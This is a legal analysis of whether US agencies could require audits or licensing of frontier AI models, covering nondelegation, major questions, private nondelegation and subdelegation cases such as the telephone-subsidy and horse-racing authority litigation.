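The Commerce Department would need a statute to require every developer to comply with the Accord's controls and audits before releasing a frontier model. A court could rule against the department because the statute did not authorize the requirement, or because it did so in such open terms that Congress had given away its own power to make law. Challengers win far more often on the first ground, but the second determines how much Congress itself has to decide when it writes an AI law.

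### How much a statute must settle

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set the duty on imported barium dioxide at four cents a pound and allowed the president to raise or lower it by up to half if an investigation showed that the change would equalize American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge raised it to six cents, and an importer objected that only Congress could set duties. The Supreme Court upheld the statute because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow. Congress had specified the purpose of any change in the duty and limited its size.

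In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the Court struck down a provision that let President Roosevelt ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas. The subject was narrow, but Congress had not specified when or for what purpose the president should impose the ban. A one-sentence law allowing the president to forbid the release of any frontier model would have the same defect, however few companies it affected. Later that year, in *Schechter Poultry*, the Court struck down a law that let the president approve codes of conduct for whole industries.

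Congress's guidance must also be detailed enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has followed it, as the majority noted in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. An agency needs little guidance to define a country grain elevator, but much more to make rules that affect the entire national economy. Even so, the Court has accepted some very broad instructions, including one to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

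*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows what a comparable instruction for AI might look like. It defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose officials thought a model had a one-in-a-million chance of helping to cause a pandemic that killed ten million people. The expected toll would be ten deaths, which a modest medical benefit could outweigh. At a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would be 10,000. The definition does not settle how officials should choose between such estimates when nobody has good data. The definition would probably still pass the test, because it specifies what an agency must weigh, and a court could overturn a decision that ignored either the benefits or the risk.

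### The telephone-subsidy case

The Supreme Court applied this test most recently on 27 June 2025, in the telephone-subsidy case. The FCC sets the carriers' payments by dividing the fund's projected expenses for the next quarter by the carriers' total projected revenue. Each carrier then pays that fraction of its own revenue. If the fund needs 25% of all revenue, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue owes $25 million, which it may pass on to its customers. Congress had not set a rate or a maximum.

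Consumers' Research argued that these payments were taxes, and that a tax law needs a numerical limit. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, replied that the Court had refused to create a special rule for taxes in *J.W. Hampton* and again in 1989. She also thought a numerical rule would do little good. A law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would satisfy the rule but barely limit the agency, while a law that set tight limits in words would fail.

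She then applied the ordinary test. The FCC had to collect a "sufficient" amount, which she read as both a minimum and a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions if he ordered 500 pizzas. But this limit works only if the statute also specifies what the money is for. Kagan found that it did, because Congress had named the beneficiaries and required that the services be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers.

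Congress had also described universal service as "an evolving level" of service, and Consumers' Research objected that this let the FCC redefine the program at will. Kagan disagreed, reasoning that a law guaranteeing everyone a landline would have become obsolete and that the FCC still had to apply the same criteria to each new technology. This is probably the most useful part of the decision for AI. Congress could let an agency update its tests as models change without listing them in the statute, as long as the statute specified what the tests were meant to prevent.

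Other parts of the statute let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. Kagan, writing for the majority, declined to decide whether Congress had given enough guidance there, because Consumers' Research had made no argument specific to those provisions.

The majority also found that the private company that administers the fund only gave advice. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy, and anyone who objects to one of its decisions can ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh. Consumers' Research complained that the FCC almost never changed the company's figures. Kagan answered that the legal test is whether the agency has the final say, not how often it disagrees. The appeals court had held that the two delegations were unconstitutional in combination even if each was lawful alone.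 The majority treated the two questions as separate and rejected that holding.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority and wrote separately to defend the test. Congress has given presidents discretion since 1789, he argued, and judges have never found a principled way to decide how much is too much. He thought courts had already reduced the danger of excessive delegation by no longer deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and by requiring clear authorization for major rules. He added that the limits on delegation are weaker in national security and foreign policy, where the president has powers of his own. He did worry about delegation to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss. That concern would not apply to a Commerce Department rule, but it could apply to an AI commission if Congress made it independent.

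Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He accepted the intelligible-principle test for the purposes of the case but thought the statute failed it. The Court had never, he wrote, let an agency tax people at home without a rate set by Congress, or at least a cap. He pointed out that carriers paid less than 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 and nearly 37% in 2025, although Congress had not changed the statute. Spending had nearly doubled after inflation. The majority answered that several programs were only starting in 1998, and that the fund's inflation-adjusted charges had risen only from $7.4 billion in 1999 to $8.4 billion in 2024. (Part of the increase in the percentage came from a decline in the telephone revenue on which carriers pay.)

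Gorsuch also accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it. Congress had told the FCC to "consider" whether most households already had a service, and the FCC had long treated this as one factor among several, but the majority made it a requirement. The decision therefore does not imply that a statute can merely list considerations for an agency to balance.

### The case for a stricter test

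Gorsuch's best argument is that the present test lets members of Congress avoid responsibility, because they can announce a popular goal and leave an agency to impose the costs. If they had to set a cap, even an absurdly high one, they would have to explain their votes on it, so they would not set one that high. He also argued that people cannot plan around rules made by the executive, because those rules change with each administration. AI developers saw this happen with Biden's AI order.

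Gorsuch also gave a reason not to substitute the major questions doctrine for limits on delegation. That doctrine helps when a statute is unclear, but only a limit on delegation can stop Congress from giving away its power in plain words.

A stricter legal test, however, needs a line that judges can apply, and a numerical cap works less well for safety than for taxes. Congress could cap the number of days an agency may delay a release, but it could not express "safe enough" as a single number covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. If it required, for example, a certain score on a named evaluation, developers could soon train models to pass without making them safer. A stricter legal test would also endanger existing laws. Kagan mentioned the charges that fund the Federal Reserve and federal deposit insurance, for which Congress set no figure, although Gorsuch distinguished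 these as fees for a service or for a cost that the payer imposes.

The case for flexibility seems stronger for AI than it was for telephones, because the dangers and the methods of measuring them are changing faster. But Gorsuch is right that an agency cannot determine from its expertise how much risk the public should accept. Congress can leave the choice of tests to specialists and still decide which harms matter, whom the law covers and what happens to a model that fails.

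### The major questions doctrine and the tariff decision

Courts can stop an agency from using a statute too ambitiously without finding the statute unconstitutional. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorized it. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that the education secretary's emergency power to "waive or modify" rules on student loans did not allow him to cancel $430 billion of debt. A year earlier, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court refused to let the agency use a provision on the "best system of emission reduction" to move the country's power plants away from coal.

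The Supreme Court also struck down the president's emergency tariffs, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February 2026. Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. He imposed duties of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and the combined rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. Lower courts had ruled against him but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

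The justices held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine:

| Justices | Conclusion | Role of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No power to impose tariffs | The president needed clear authorization and had none |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No power to impose tariffs | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer |
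| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Dissented | Kavanaugh, joined by the other two, argued that it should not apply to foreign affairs |

Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that the power to tax belongs to Congress, that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years, and that Congress normally delegates tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits. Justice Elena Kagan reached the same result from the text. She counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the relevant provision, which combine into 99 possible actions, and found that none of the 98 other than the one in dispute involved raising revenue.

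The three justices who relied on the doctrine do not entirely agree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's powers, so a president who claims an extraordinary power must find plain words granting it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute in context and would accept less obvious signs of what Congress meant. The difference could matter for an AI rule if the statute supported the government's reading without stating it.

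Whether a court sees an AI standard as domestic regulation or as national security could matter even more. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have applied the doctrine to domestic rules but would have exempted the tariffs. Roberts rejected exceptions for emergencies and for tariffs, but left room for Congress to give presidents more flexibility in other security matters. The government would therefore have good reason to describe a safety standard as protection against foreign hackers. That description would be less convincing if the standard applied equally to a model with only American users.

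### Three statutes and one safety standard

Suppose the Commerce Department issued a rule that no developer may offer a new frontier model to users in the United States until an outside auditor has certified its safeguards. The rule would probably raise a major question, because it would give the department control over whether an important industry could sell its main product. Officials might look for authority in three places.

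**The NIST statutes** are the closest in subject but grant the least power. They support voluntary standards and testing, and give NIST no power over a developer that declines. Congress can provide for binding technical standards, as it did in section 11331 of Title 40, which lets the commerce secretary make information-security standards compulsory for federal agencies' own systems. A court would not need the major questions doctrine to reject the imaginary rule, because no word in NIST's AI provision even arguably means "prohibit".

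Export-control law lets the Commerce Department forbid some exports. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the department cited in June 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's models. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the department's regulations lets it require a license for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

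But an American who uses an American company's model in Ohio is not exporting anything. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but that still requires a foreign recipient. Under section 4817, officials identifying a technology for control must consider its development in foreign countries, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well they would limit its spread to other countries. None of these criteria concerns whether the technology is safe for Americans to use.

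It is uncertain how far the law covers even foreign users. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that export rules have long covered software and source code but were built around transferring an identifiable item. A user who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the department's export office has said that potential access alone to controlled information is not a release. In May 2025, the same office rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. Export-control law might therefore support a license condition that keeps a dangerous model from foreign intelligence services, but it is a poor basis for a general domestic audit requirement.

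**The Defense Production Act.** Ball and Frazier review the act's three main parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept defense contracts and give them priority. The government could perhaps use this to get early access to a model it was buying, but that differs from deciding whether the developer may serve anyone else. Title III offers loans, grants and other incentives for production. Apart from its antitrust provision, Title VII mainly lets officials collect information, including by inspecting a company's books, records and property, to find weaknesses in the industrial base.

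The government's best textual argument, which Ball and Frazier do not discuss, is that Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense, on conditions he thinks necessary. Read alone, that language might let him require a developer to pass an audit. But section 101(b) bars him from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and critical, and that defense needs cannot be met without seriously disrupting that market. A model is hard to call scarce, because its developer can copy it at almost no cost. The chips that run it may be scarce, but a rule for allocating chips would not be a safety standard. Title VII gives firmer support for demanding existing test results than for demanding the model itself, and neither demand would let officials forbid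 a release.

Officials might also turn to IEEPA, though Ball and Frazier dismiss using it for vetting as a stretch. The tariff decision did not settle the full scope of the president's powers under IEEPA, but he must still identify a threat that comes largely from abroad and act on property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A domestic release by an American company would often not involve such property.

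### Whether any agency already has the power

No federal agency now appears to have general authority to require vetting or licensing of frontier models. Just Security points out that the June order invokes no statute that could support a mandatory permit system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has nevertheless taken control over releases without explicit authority from Congress.

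The best counterargument is that the government does not need an AI safety statute if it can apply a broad security statute to AI. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that export-control powers look broad enough at first glance to cover AI systems, though their application is unsettled. Congress often writes security laws broadly because it cannot predict the next threat, and Kavanaugh's opinions suggest that at least three justices would be reluctant to demand more precise wording. If a developer cannot reliably separate foreign users from American ones, a valid restriction on foreign users may also stop the release to Americans.

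This argument has force for a temporary order about one model and a specific foreign threat, but it is much weaker for a permanent standard covering every frontier developer. A side effect on American users does not give the department power to regulate them as an end in itself, and a developer that found a reliable way to exclude foreign users could escape the restriction without making its model any safer. Justices who apply the major questions doctrine would also count the theory's novelty against it. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, calls the June controls unprecedented.

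Congress could remove most of this uncertainty. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill combines transparency requirements, independent audits and incident reports with an emergency power. The bill does not prove that agencies lack such powers today, since members sometimes propose laws to confirm existing powers, and courts give little weight to bills that have not passed. If it did pass, a challenger could no longer argue that Congress had never authorized audits. Challengers would then most likely target the emergency power, and a court would ask whether Congress had specified what counts as an emergency and what officials may do about it.

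## Have the developers been given government power?

The Accord's six signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards. If officials gave those standards legal force, a court would have to apply the private nondelegation doctrine.

Private parties may help the government, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), only if they "function subordinately" to a federal agency that has authority over their activities. A reviewer can apply that rule as four questions:

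1. Is the body that makes the decision private?
2. Does its decision have legal effect on people who have not agreed to it?
3. Can an agency approve, change or reject the decision before it takes effect?
4. Who investigates and punishes violations, and does an agency control them?

The doctrine does not apply if the body is part of the government, or if its decisions bind only those who agreed to them. If a private body's decisions bind outsiders and no agency can block them before they take effect, the scheme is almost certainly unlawful. Appeals courts disagree about the fourth question, and in early December 2026 the Supreme Court was about to consider whether to resolve it.

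### The New Deal cases

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade associations write "codes of fair competition" for their own industries. Once the president approved a code, every business in the industry had to follow it, including those outside the association, and violations were crimes. The Schechter brothers, who ran kosher poultry businesses in Brooklyn, were convicted of violating the code for New York's live-poultry trade by, among other things, selling an unfit chicken and letting customers choose individual birds. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions.

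The government had argued that the industry's part in writing the codes made them more acceptable. The Court thought it made them worse, because Congress could not turn trade associations into legislatures. But as the Sixth Circuit pointed out in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), a case about horse racing, the associations did not make the final decision. The president could do as he liked with their proposals, so legally the associations were only advisers. The statute failed because Congress had given the president so little guidance.

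*Schechter* therefore shows that a president's signature does not solve the problem. If President Trump ordered every frontier developer to obey standards that the Accord's companies had written, he would be doing roughly what President Roosevelt did with the poultry code, but without even a vague statute authorizing the order.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), by contrast, companies could set binding rules with miners' representatives without any official's approval. Congress had put a 15% tax on coal sales and refunded nine-tenths of it to producers that accepted an industry code. If producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every producer in the code had to observe those hours. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. The Court called this "legislative delegation in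 its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules were competitors of the people who had to obey them. It also saw the tax as a penalty for staying out, so it did not matter that joining the code was nominally voluntary.

Congress might pass a similar law for AI, requiring all developers to observe a testing period once those with two-thirds of the industry's computing power had agreed on it. Even if the period were sensible, a company with one model and little cash would have to follow a rule set by its rivals.

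Under the coal law that Congress rewrote in 1937, boards of producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, disapprove or modify them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The producers still knew more about coal than the commissioners did and wanted high prices, but they no longer made the decision. The Court relied on this case when it upheld the telephone-subsidy program in 2025.

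### Private bodies and legal effects

A body can be part of the government even if Congress calls it private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was a government entity for constitutional purposes. Congress had created it by a special law to pursue government objectives, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

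The current litigation centers on the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (the racing authority), which regulates thoroughbred racing. Under the same test, the racing authority is instead private, according to Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's Fifth Circuit opinion in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). Its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress gave it a role, and its own nominating committee chooses its directors.

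Regular meetings among six companies are plainly private under this test. The committee of about ten people that Trump mentioned is harder to classify. If he appointed its members and gave it a permanent role in supervising developers, a court might treat it as part of the government. The private nondelegation doctrine would then not apply, but the committee would need a statute to give it power, and its members might need formal appointments as federal officers.

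Influence alone does not show that developers have been given government power. For example, Ross Perot sued unsuccessfully after the sponsor of the 1996 presidential debates left him out. The Federal Election Commission required debate sponsors to use objective criteria for choosing candidates but let them pick the criteria, and Perot argued that the agency had given its power away. In *Perot v. FEC* (1996), the D.C. Circuit agreed that an agency may not shift its statutory responsibilities to a private actor, but it found that the FEC had not done so. The sponsor was deciding who would appear at its own event, within limits that the agency set and interpreted.

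A statute that required each developer to write and follow its own safety plan would resemble the debate rule, because Google's plan would bind only Google. The doctrine would become relevant if Google's plan determined what a competitor must do.

### Due process and the separation of powers

*Carter Coal* contains two objections that lawyers often treat as one. The first is that private companies were making law, which only Congress may do. The second, on which the Court rested its conclusion, is that a law allowing companies to regulate their competitors deprives those competitors of liberty and property without due process, in violation of the Fifth Amendment.

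The objections about bias and the separation of powers call for different remedies. A board of retired professors with no money in AI would meet the objection about bias. But if its rules bound developers without any agency's approval, it would still violate the separation of powers, because no elected official would be responsible for the rules. A board of rival developers with the same power would have both problems. Giving an agency the final say cures the separation-of-powers problem and usually reduces the problem of bias, since the agency is then the one regulating.

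The due process objection can succeed on its own, as it did in later litigation over Amtrak. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together. Amtrak runs on tracks that belong to freight railroads, which had to give its trains priority and feared that the standards would cost them money. The D.C. Circuit struck the arrangement down in 2013 as a delegation to a private company. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2015 because Amtrak was governmental. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck the arrangement down again, holding that giving a self-interested company power to regulate its competitors violates due process even if the company is part of the government. In 2018 the same court let the standards go ahead after removing an arbitration clause, because without that clause nobody could impose Amtrak's preferences over the agency's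 refusal.

The horse-racing plaintiffs also raised a due process claim and lost. Duncan pointed to conflict-of-interest rules that bar people from the racing authority's board if they have a financial interest in the horses or sell goods or services to their owners. Even after a trial, the plaintiffs' evidence of bias was little more than the biographies of board and committee members. A challenger could make this case much more easily against the Accord's companies, because it could be established without a trial that they compete with the smaller developers their standards would affect.

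Due process also applies to state laws, although the federal separation of powers does not. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that let nearby property owners block a home for the elderly poor. A state law that let established developers block a newcomer's model could be challenged on the same ground, even if the state's own constitution permitted it.

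### Whether there is a separate doctrine

Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, thinks lower courts have combined these cases into a doctrine that the Supreme Court never adopted. In *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023), he argues that the same limit applies whether Congress delegates legislative power to a private or a public recipient, and that this limit requires Congress to supply an intelligible principle. He reads *Carter Coal* as a due process decision. He agrees that private power poses special dangers but thinks other parts of the Constitution deal with them.

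The disagreement would matter most for a disinterested private body. Suppose Congress wrote detailed safety criteria and told a non-profit of independent engineers to set the passing scores, with no agency reviewing the scores. The nondelegation doctrine would allow this if Volokh is right, but not under the view most appeals courts take.

Supporters of a separate doctrine begin with the Constitution's text. Justice Samuel Alito argued in the 2015 Amtrak case that the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, and gives private companies neither. An agency official who writes a rule can at least claim to be carrying out a statute on the president's behalf. Dina Mishra's 2015 article, which Duncan cites, proposes a doctrine based on executive power and treats law enforcement as a typical executive task. The Sixth Circuit emphasizes accountability,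 reasoning that a private corporation should not hold unchecked federal power when no one elected or nominated it and no one can impeach it.

Volokh seems to be right about *Carter Coal*, where the Court rested its conclusion on the Fifth Amendment. But his broader view is not a reliable defense of an unsupervised AI standards body, because the Supreme Court's 2025 majority upheld the private company's role in the telephone program on the ground that the FCC remained in control. Even in cases that involve no competitor, appeals courts now ask whether an agency has that control.

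His approach would still constrain private regulators. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, joined him and the Competitive Enterprise Institute in asking the Supreme Court to treat the racing authority's directors as "officers of the United States". They argue that people in continuing positions who wield significant federal power are officers, whatever Congress calls their employer. The president, a department head or a court would then have to appoint the directors. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because it had found the racing authority private. In response to the worry that Congress could evade the appointment rules by hiring a corporation, the court said the private nondelegation doctrine already stops the corporation from acting unsupervised.

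Both sides would probably object to a private AI regulator that could bind the industry by itself. One would demand that an agency supervise it, and the other could insist that its members be properly appointed.

### The horse-racing authority

Before 2020, 38 state systems regulated horse racing in the United States. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put thoroughbred racing under national rules and gave much of the work to a private non-profit, the racing authority. The authority drafts rules on doping and track safety and sends them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Anyone who takes part in races the statute covers must register and agree to obey the rules. The comparison is useful for AI policy because Congress, like supporters of industry standards, wanted rules from people who know the field.

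At first the FTC had to approve any rule from the racing authority that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit struck the statute down in 2022, and Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree that this solved the problem with the rules. The challengers complained that the racing authority still wrote the first draft, but Duncan replied that the drafting had never been the problem. They also feared that a bad rule could bind people for months while the FTC worked on a replacement. Both courts thought the FTC could prevent this, for example by postponing when new rules take effect. Texas noted that the FTC, unlike the FCC in the telephone case, neither appoints the private body's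 board nor approves its budget. The Fifth Circuit considered this less important than control over the rules' content.

#### Two views of enforcement

The courts disagree about enforcement. The racing authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and suspensions, and sue in federal court. A second private body does most of this work in doping cases. Anyone penalized can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, each of which reviews the case afresh.

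Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, writing for the Sixth Circuit in December 2025, thought this review was enough to defeat the challenge. The plaintiffs had attacked the statute on its face, so they had to show it could never operate lawfully. Sutton gave the example of a jockey caught on camera whipping a horse too much. There would be no search or subpoena, and the only dispute would be over the size of the penalty, which the FTC could reverse. He also thought the FTC could use its power over the rules to control enforcement, even by requiring the racing authority to ask permission before opening a case. In September 2025, the racing authority had itself proposed a rule that would require it to get FTC approval before issuing a subpoena or filing a civil suit.

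Sutton did not decide whether a private body may bring such suits on its own initiative. The racing authority had never done so, and he preferred to wait for a real case.

The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 11 June 2026. Judge Duncan treated investigating, searching, charging and suing as enforcement, and the racing authority could do all of them without asking the FTC. He wrote that by the time the agency reviewed a penalty, "the horse was already out of the barn". In one case, private investigators searched the trailer of a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance there. The racing authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. In another case, a woman was fined $55,000 and banned for four years, then settled, so the FTC never ruled on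 whether she deserved either penalty.

Duncan compared the arrangement to a city letting car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, subject to police review. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

He also denied that the FTC could fix the problem with a rule, because Congress had divided the work among the FTC and the two private bodies, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute. When Congress wanted the FTC to decide whether to bring a case, as with certain deceptive horse sales, it allowed the racing authority only to "recommend" action. Sutton thought Congress had already given the FTC the power to control enforcement by rule, so using that power would not rewrite the statute.

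The Fifth Circuit gives the more realistic account of enforcement. An investigation can ruin a business before anyone reviews the result, and a company that fears the cost of fighting will often settle. A penalty also takes effect at once unless the judge or the FTC suspends it, which weakens Sutton's point that no penalty becomes final without a chance for FTC review. But the challengers had to show that the statute can never operate lawfully, and Sutton has a good argument that this is hard to show if even a modest number of cases would go through a fair review before causing harm. He left room for someone who suffers a serious penalty to sue later on the facts of that case.

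Congress could avoid most of this dispute by writing an AI law that has agency staff decide whom to investigate and charge. Private auditors could still examine models and report their findings.

#### The petitions to the Supreme Court

Parties have asked the Supreme Court to review both decisions. Oklahoma and its allies filed their petition on 15 May 2026, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The federal government petitioned against the Fifth Circuit's ruling in August. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government argues that the judges misapplied the doctrine, ignored the limits on facial challenges and underestimated the FTC's powers. Gulf Coast Racing, one of the plaintiffs in the Fifth Circuit, filed a petition on the appointment of the directors.

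The justices were due to consider the petition in the Fifth Circuit case in early December 2026. They hear only a small share of the cases they are asked to take, but a split between appeals courts and a request from the government each make a hearing more likely. In September, the docket-tracking site Supreme Court Report used a statistical model to estimate a 62% chance of a hearing for the government's petition, compared with about 4% for an average petition from a party that pays the filing fee.

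The Court might still decide little that bears on AI. The government has asked it only whether the enforcement provisions are invalid on their face. The Court could hold that they are not, because some cases, such as that of the jockey on film, raise no problem, without deciding whether private searches and lawsuits are allowed. If it agreed with the Fifth Circuit, Congress would need to put an agency in charge of investigations from the start, and a private AI inspectorate with its own subpoena power would not be allowed.

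### Agencies that pass their power to outsiders

The cases so far mostly concern schemes that Congress designed. An agency might also decide on its own to let outsiders do part of its job, which lawyers call subdelegation. The leading case is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (D.C. Cir. 2004).

A 1996 statute required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors that could not otherwise compete effectively. Congress told the FCC to decide which parts. For the switches that served homes and small businesses, the FCC left much of that decision to state utility commissions, reasoning that they knew their local markets. The court held that the FCC could not delegate the decision to them. Courts presume that an agency head may delegate work to the agency's staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has clearly allowed it.

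The court reasoned that when an outsider decides, the public can no longer tell whom to hold responsible, and that the outsider's aims may differ from the agency's. The second reason applies with more force to developers than to state commissions, because the commissions are public bodies with a duty to their citizens, while developers have a duty to their shareholders. The FCC had offered to hear complaints about the states' decisions, but the court thought this promise of later review was too vague to save the arrangement.

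Under the court's ruling, an agency may still use outsiders to gather facts or give advice, provided it makes the decision itself. An agency with broad discretion over permits may also make a permit depend on someone else's approval, if that approval is reasonably connected to the agency's own task. The court's examples included a national seashore that required drivers to have a permit from a neighboring town.

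This last category could matter for AI audits. If a statute gave the Commerce Department broad discretion to license certain exports, the department might reasonably ask an applicant for an independent report on how well it protects its model weights from theft. A rule granting licenses to all companies with a favorable report from a particular auditor, and only to those companies, would be much riskier. The auditor would then be making the licensing decision, and the department would have to show that Congress had allowed this.

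*U.S. Telecom* rests on statutory interpretation, so Congress can still authorize subdelegation within constitutional limits. The case also gives challengers a simpler argument than the private nondelegation doctrine does. A small developer can challenge a scheme by showing that no statute allowed the agency to hand over the decision, without having to persuade a court that the scheme violates the Constitution.

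### Four versions of the standards meetings

Suppose the Accord's companies meet and agree that an outside evaluator should test every new frontier model for at least two weeks before release.

If each company applies this standard only to its own models, nobody has received government power. The standard may still hurt outsiders. Customers and insurers might come to expect the two weeks, and Nvidia, which signed the Accord, could in theory refuse to sell chips to a developer that skipped them. For a small company, losing its chip supply would be worse than most fines. But Nvidia would be using its market position rather than government authority, which is a matter for antitrust law.

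The Commerce Department might instead study the standard and issue it as a rule for all developers. If a statute let the department regulate releases, it would matter little that the companies wrote the standard, as in *Sunshine Anthracite*, as long as officials could lengthen, shorten or drop the two-week period. If the statute required the department to approve any industry standard consistent with the statute's purposes, and gave it no other power over the standard, the statute would have the same defect as the original horse-racing law.

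The department could accept the companies' text unchanged, but under ordinary administrative law it would have to answer serious objections. Suppose a developer with 30 employees commented that two weeks of outside testing would cost more than it earns from the model. Officials would have to explain why the benefit justified the cost, or why an exception for small developers would be unsafe. It would not be enough to reply that the six companies had agreed on two weeks.

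A third version looks similar but is much harder to defend. The department's rule might require developers to follow "the current edition" of the companies' standard. Officials would have reviewed only the edition that existed when they issued the rule. If the companies later lengthened the required testing from two weeks to three months, every competitor would have to comply, even though no official had approved the change.

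The rule would then fail the third question, because the companies' decision would bind outsiders before any agency had approved it. The department could argue that it can repeal its rule whenever it disagrees, much as the FTC can change the racing authority's rules, but those rules go to the FTC before they take effect, and the Fifth Circuit treated that as critical. The rule would also conflict with *U.S. Telecom* unless Congress had allowed the department to delegate its power in this way. The usual solution is to refer to a dated edition of the standard and repeat the rulemaking when the standard changes. Under federal publication rules, when an agency incorporates an outside document in a regulation, only the approved edition becomes law. The delay is a real problem in a field where a test can be obsolete within months, and an agency might need a faster procedure for updates, but an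 official would still have to approve each one.

Finally, the companies might set up a body to fine developers that ignore the standard. Members could agree by contract to pay its fines, but other developers could refuse to pay because a private body has no power to punish nonmembers.

Only a statute could change that, and it would have to survive every objection raised in these cases. If executives of the six companies sat on the body, a competitor could challenge the statute on due process as well as separation-of-powers grounds. If Congress instead chose members with no stake in the industry and gave an agency full review of every fine, the scheme would have a reasonable chance of being upheld under the Sixth Circuit's approach. In the Fifth Circuit, it would probably fail if the body could search a developer's records or bring charges without the agency's permission.

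The severity of the penalty could matter too. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organization, writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the commission reviewed the decision, because the firm would be out of business by the time the commission could overturn the expulsion. An order to keep a model off the market for six months might have a similar effect on a developer whose rivals release new models every few months, so an agency would need to review the order before it took effect.

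## Is the commitment voluntary in fact?

Officials and companies describe the Accord, the June order and the CAISI testing agreements as voluntary. An agency needs a statute to impose a requirement and normally has to let the public comment first, while an official who only makes a request usually needs neither a statute nor public comment. This gives officials a reason to present requirements as requests, so American courts examine what happens to a company that refuses rather than relying on the label.

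The government can lawfully compel companies to do things, as tax offices and food inspectors do every day. If developers had no real choice about a commitment, the government has to show that it had the authority to require it and followed the right procedure, which it can sometimes do.

### What refusal costs

Suppose a developer declines to let CAISI test a new model. If CAISI then sends the developer no findings, the developer loses a free service. If hospitals and banks hesitate to buy the model as a result, the loss could be large, but customers need no legal authority to refuse to buy it. If Commerce Department officials respond by blocking the model's sale abroad, they are penalizing the refusal, and they must be able to cite a law that lets them block sales for that reason.

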